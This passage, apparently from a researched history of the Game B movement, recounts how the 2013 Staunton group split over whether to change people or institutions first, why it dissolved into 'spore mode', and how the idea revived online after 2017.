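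The second faction put its hopes in psychotechnologies, which are practices and tools that change how people think or feel. Jenny Stefanotti's examples on Denizen ranged from meditation and yoga to psychedelic drugs. Hall defined the term more broadly, as anything people make that changes the setting in which a mind develops. This includes writing, because a child who grows up among readers develops differently from one whose culture has only speech. Hall credited the word to the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke but didn't say when he learned it, so the group may have used other words in 2013.

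The best argument for starting with people is that institutions are made up of people. Rutt compared people to Lego bricks and said that more capable people give a designer more freedom in what to build. Julyan Davey, a facilitator and former climate activist, told him on The Jim Rutt Show that people who act out of old injuries recreate those injuries in the world around them. If he is right, a commune whose members still crave status will soon develop a hierarchy, whatever its rules.

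The case for starting with institutions is that most people can't change much while everything around them stays the same. Rutt guessed that between 2 and 5 per cent could live by new values inside Game A. He counted himself among them because he had scored as more disagreeable than 99 per cent of people on a personality test. He also doubted that old psychological injuries were the whole problem. He said he'd had a happy childhood and had still absorbed the belief that possessions bring status. If people learn such values from the culture around them, therapy doesn't change the source.

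Rutt told Denizen that neither he nor Hall had been at the extremes. He admitted he had been "somewhat myopic" about the benefits of improving people, and thought Hall had been more balanced. Hall remembered arriving as a technology entrepreneur who was at ease with institutions and frightened by the idea of working on his own emotional intelligence, but the other side's conversations intrigued him. He became frustrated when people took up what he called "somewhat militant" positions and stopped getting along.

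Neither man named anyone in the personal-change faction, and no account by a committed member is known. The faction's case is known mainly from Rutt, who leaned the other way, and from later sympathisers such as Davey. Rebel Wisdom may have more material. It intended its 2019 interviews for a larger film with more of the original members, but released the film incomplete and apologised to those it had left out.

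Both men later decided that the group needed both kinds of change. Rutt told Davey that the two kinds of change have to evolve together, and asked how the group could have been so stupid. In *Me on Liv Beoree's WinWin Podcast*, he called this a "coupled spiral" of human capacity and institutional quality. For example, good schools produce more capable adults, who can then run better schools.

The argument depends on the assumption that people and institutions make each other more effective. Suppose a community's success equals the capacity of its members multiplied by the quality of its institutions. Each starts at 1, and the group has the time and money to add 4 points in total. Adding all 4 to one gives 5 × 1, or 5, while adding 2 to each gives 3 × 3, or 9. If success were the sum of the two, every split would give 6, and balance would make no difference.

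Even if Rutt is right that both kinds of work are needed, a small group still has to decide what to do next. Davey suggested that each person alternate between inner and outer work, an idea Rutt said was new to him. Rutt concluded that some members of a Game B community could build its institutions while newcomers relied on those institutions for support as they shed old habits. Perhaps the two factions could have divided the work this way in 2013.

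### Why did the argument end the group?

Rutt told Denizen that the members were already busy with different projects. They tried to build their own discussion site from a copy of Reddit's source code and to raise philanthropic money. He did not say that either effort succeeded. The online community was growing, but its members wanted different things and fell into "rancor and argument". Rutt found it ironic that people designing a new civilisation could not make a community of perhaps a hundred people work.

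The group's size is also a problem for Hall and Rutt's theory, because they expected people to cooperate in groups of up to about 150, and this one was smaller. Unlike hunter-gatherers in a band, its members knew each other mostly online, but its collapse suggests that small size alone is not enough to keep people cooperating.

Online groups can hold together at much larger sizes. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 24*, recorded in 2019, Rutt described The Well, an online forum that opened in 1985 and never had more than 10,000 members. He thought this famously contentious forum had expelled at most ten people in over 30 years. But its members only had to tolerate each other's opinions, while the Game B group had to agree on what to build.

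When Stefanotti suggested on Denizen that governance had broken down, Rutt replied that the group had "never even had a conversation on governance". He supposed that the members had expected governance to emerge without planning. It didn't, and their attempts to bring it about failed.

The lack of a way to settle disputes explains the group's ending better than the factions do. The members disagreed about people and institutions, but many organisations survive worse disputes because they can take a vote, divide the budget or let two teams work separately. Without any such procedure, a disagreement that Rutt later considered foolish could stop everything. The group's ideals may have made matters worse, since people who want a society without hierarchy will hesitate to give anyone the power to settle an argument.

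Still, rules might not have saved the group, since a faction that lost a vote could have left. Rutt also gave this explanation years later, just after a host had suggested it to him.

Bret Weinstein is the only other participant known to have said what went wrong. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, Rutt reminded him that he had once said the group had "too many Thomas Jeffersons and not enough Ben Franklin". Rutt took this to mean that the group was too theoretical, and agreed. Laurenson, the writer who met Rutt in 2013, also found that the conversation was often so abstract it drove her "up the wall", and she took little part in the online forums.

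Weinstein's diagnosis helps explain why the argument lasted so long. Theorists can debate indefinitely whether people or institutions come first if they never build anything that could prove one side wrong. By 2019 he favoured prototypes. He told Rutt that nobody is clever enough to design the right system in advance, so people should make a good guess, try it and correct what goes wrong.

### Spore mode

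America 2 dates the cancellation of Staunton VI to August 2013 and the start of spore mode to January 2014. What happened in between is unclear. Both decisions seem to have been largely Rutt's, which suggests that he led the group in practice, if not in principle. He told Denizen that he announced spore mode once he saw that nobody could reconcile the factions. Hall remembered it as more of a joint decision, saying on The Jim Rutt Show in November 2019 that "we" had concluded that they could go no further.

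Rutt took the term from biology. Ferns and fungi reproduce by spores, which resemble tiny seeds and, he said, can lie in the ground for 50 years until conditions suit them. He recalled telling the members that it was "game over for now" but that they were not dead. He asked them to take what they had learned, including what had not worked, out into the world, where the project might one day grow again.

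Rebel Wisdom says more bluntly that the in-person project "ran into the ground after a year", though it continued as an online meeting place. Rutt conceded in 2019 that the first attempt at Game B "never quite caught fire". The group had failed as an organisation. It held no more numbered meetings, and its party had faded.

The spore metaphor doesn't help us tell whether the group's work survived. A dormant spore looks much like a dead one, so Rutt could have called the project dormant however long nothing happened. A better test is whether the people who later took up Game B used what the group had worked out or only its name.

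Stefanotti offered a third view on Denizen. She thought the fatal mistake had been expecting everyone to agree on a new civilisation, and that dispersal may have suited the task better. Rutt called this a wise way to put it. Her reading is generous, since the members dispersed only after failing to work together, but Rutt's later plans follow the same logic by not requiring communities to agree on everything before they start. He wanted many small communities to try different arrangements, some sharing wealth equally and others not, and to learn from each other's results.

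### What kept the idea alive?

In 2014 Rutt set up a Facebook group where the original members could keep in touch. It had about one post a month. Meanwhile, Hall began working in San Diego with Forrest Landry and Daniel Schmachtenberger. Schmachtenberger probably had not been at the Staunton meetings.

Rutt told Denizen that these three refined and expanded a theory that came out of Staunton. Hall gave Staunton less credit, saying that Schmachtenberger and Landry had reached much the same conclusions independently, "by sheer happenstance". Schmachtenberger came from integral theory, the philosophy associated with the writer Ken Wilber, and did not yet use the language of complexity science. Landry had his own vocabulary, and the three spent a long time learning to understand each other. Some of what people now call Game B therefore probably originated outside Staunton.

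Rutt and Weinstein later called this work the San Diego interpretation. America 2 places Schmachtenberger closer to the personal-development side of the old split, and Stefanotti had heard him say that upgrading people was the first step towards a new system. She had assumed Hall agreed, because he had run his and Schmachtenberger's supplement company, Neurohacker Collective. Hall said he was less interested in creating superhumans than in helping people recover abilities that were common before farming.

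Rutt and Schmachtenberger also disagreed about economics. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, Rutt said he had argued for four hours against Schmachtenberger's claim that a Game B economy would eliminate trade-offs. Weinstein sided with Rutt and gave the example of a photographer with limited light, who can use a fast shutter to freeze motion or a small aperture to get more of the picture sharp. With better equipment, the photographer gives up less but still has to choose. Weinstein allowed that Schmachtenberger might mean something else by "trade-offs".

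According to America 2, Hall and Schmachtenberger launched the Emergence Project in 2018, which later became the Consilience Project, with Hall responsible for "Strategic Intelligence". Weinstein partly supports this account, as he introduced Schmachtenberger on the DarkHorse Podcast as the founder of the Consilience Project. America 2 is the only source for Hall's role and for the link between the two projects.

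America 2 credits the wider revival to Weinstein's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2017. The timing fits, since Rutt said that Game B revived in 2018 and Hall thought the growth began in 2017 or 2018. Weinstein had just become well known after a dispute at Evergreen State College in Washington state, where he taught. By his own count, he had 400 Twitter followers in April 2017 and about 250,000 two years later. But nobody seems to have published figures for interest in Game B before and after the broadcast, and Hall said on The Jim Rutt Show that the revival was more or less spontaneous.

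People who searched Facebook for Game B found Rutt's almost silent group, and it grew to several thousand members. Rutt told Denizen that it had 18 or 20 subgroups, including one in Spanish and others on subjects such as parenting and education. This time the group had guidelines, which Rutt said in 2019 were sometimes too complicated for his taste but seemed to have kept the peace.

The newcomers also built the Game B Wiki, which lists 273 pages and 1,638 users. It has 69 pages about projects and only 14 about concepts, so its contributors were interested in more than theory. These counts don't show how many users were active or how many projects succeeded.

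Rutt saw the revival as a vindication. In November 2019 he pointed out on The Jim Rutt Show that the movement was growing as a network without a hierarchy, as the original group had said it should. But many online communities with no connection to the Staunton group also grow that way. Hall was pleased with the newcomers' work in 2019, but later told Denizen that people with marketing skills had spread the term widely and made it less faithful to the original ideas, a bit like pop music. The name and the broad aim clearly survived, but there is less evidence that the group's detailed work did.

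Rutt remained cautious about how far the revival had gone. On No Way Out in about 2023, he called Game B a lens on social change that might become a movement "at some point". It is unclear whether he left a complete draft of the book he was writing when he died, and no part of it is known to have been published.
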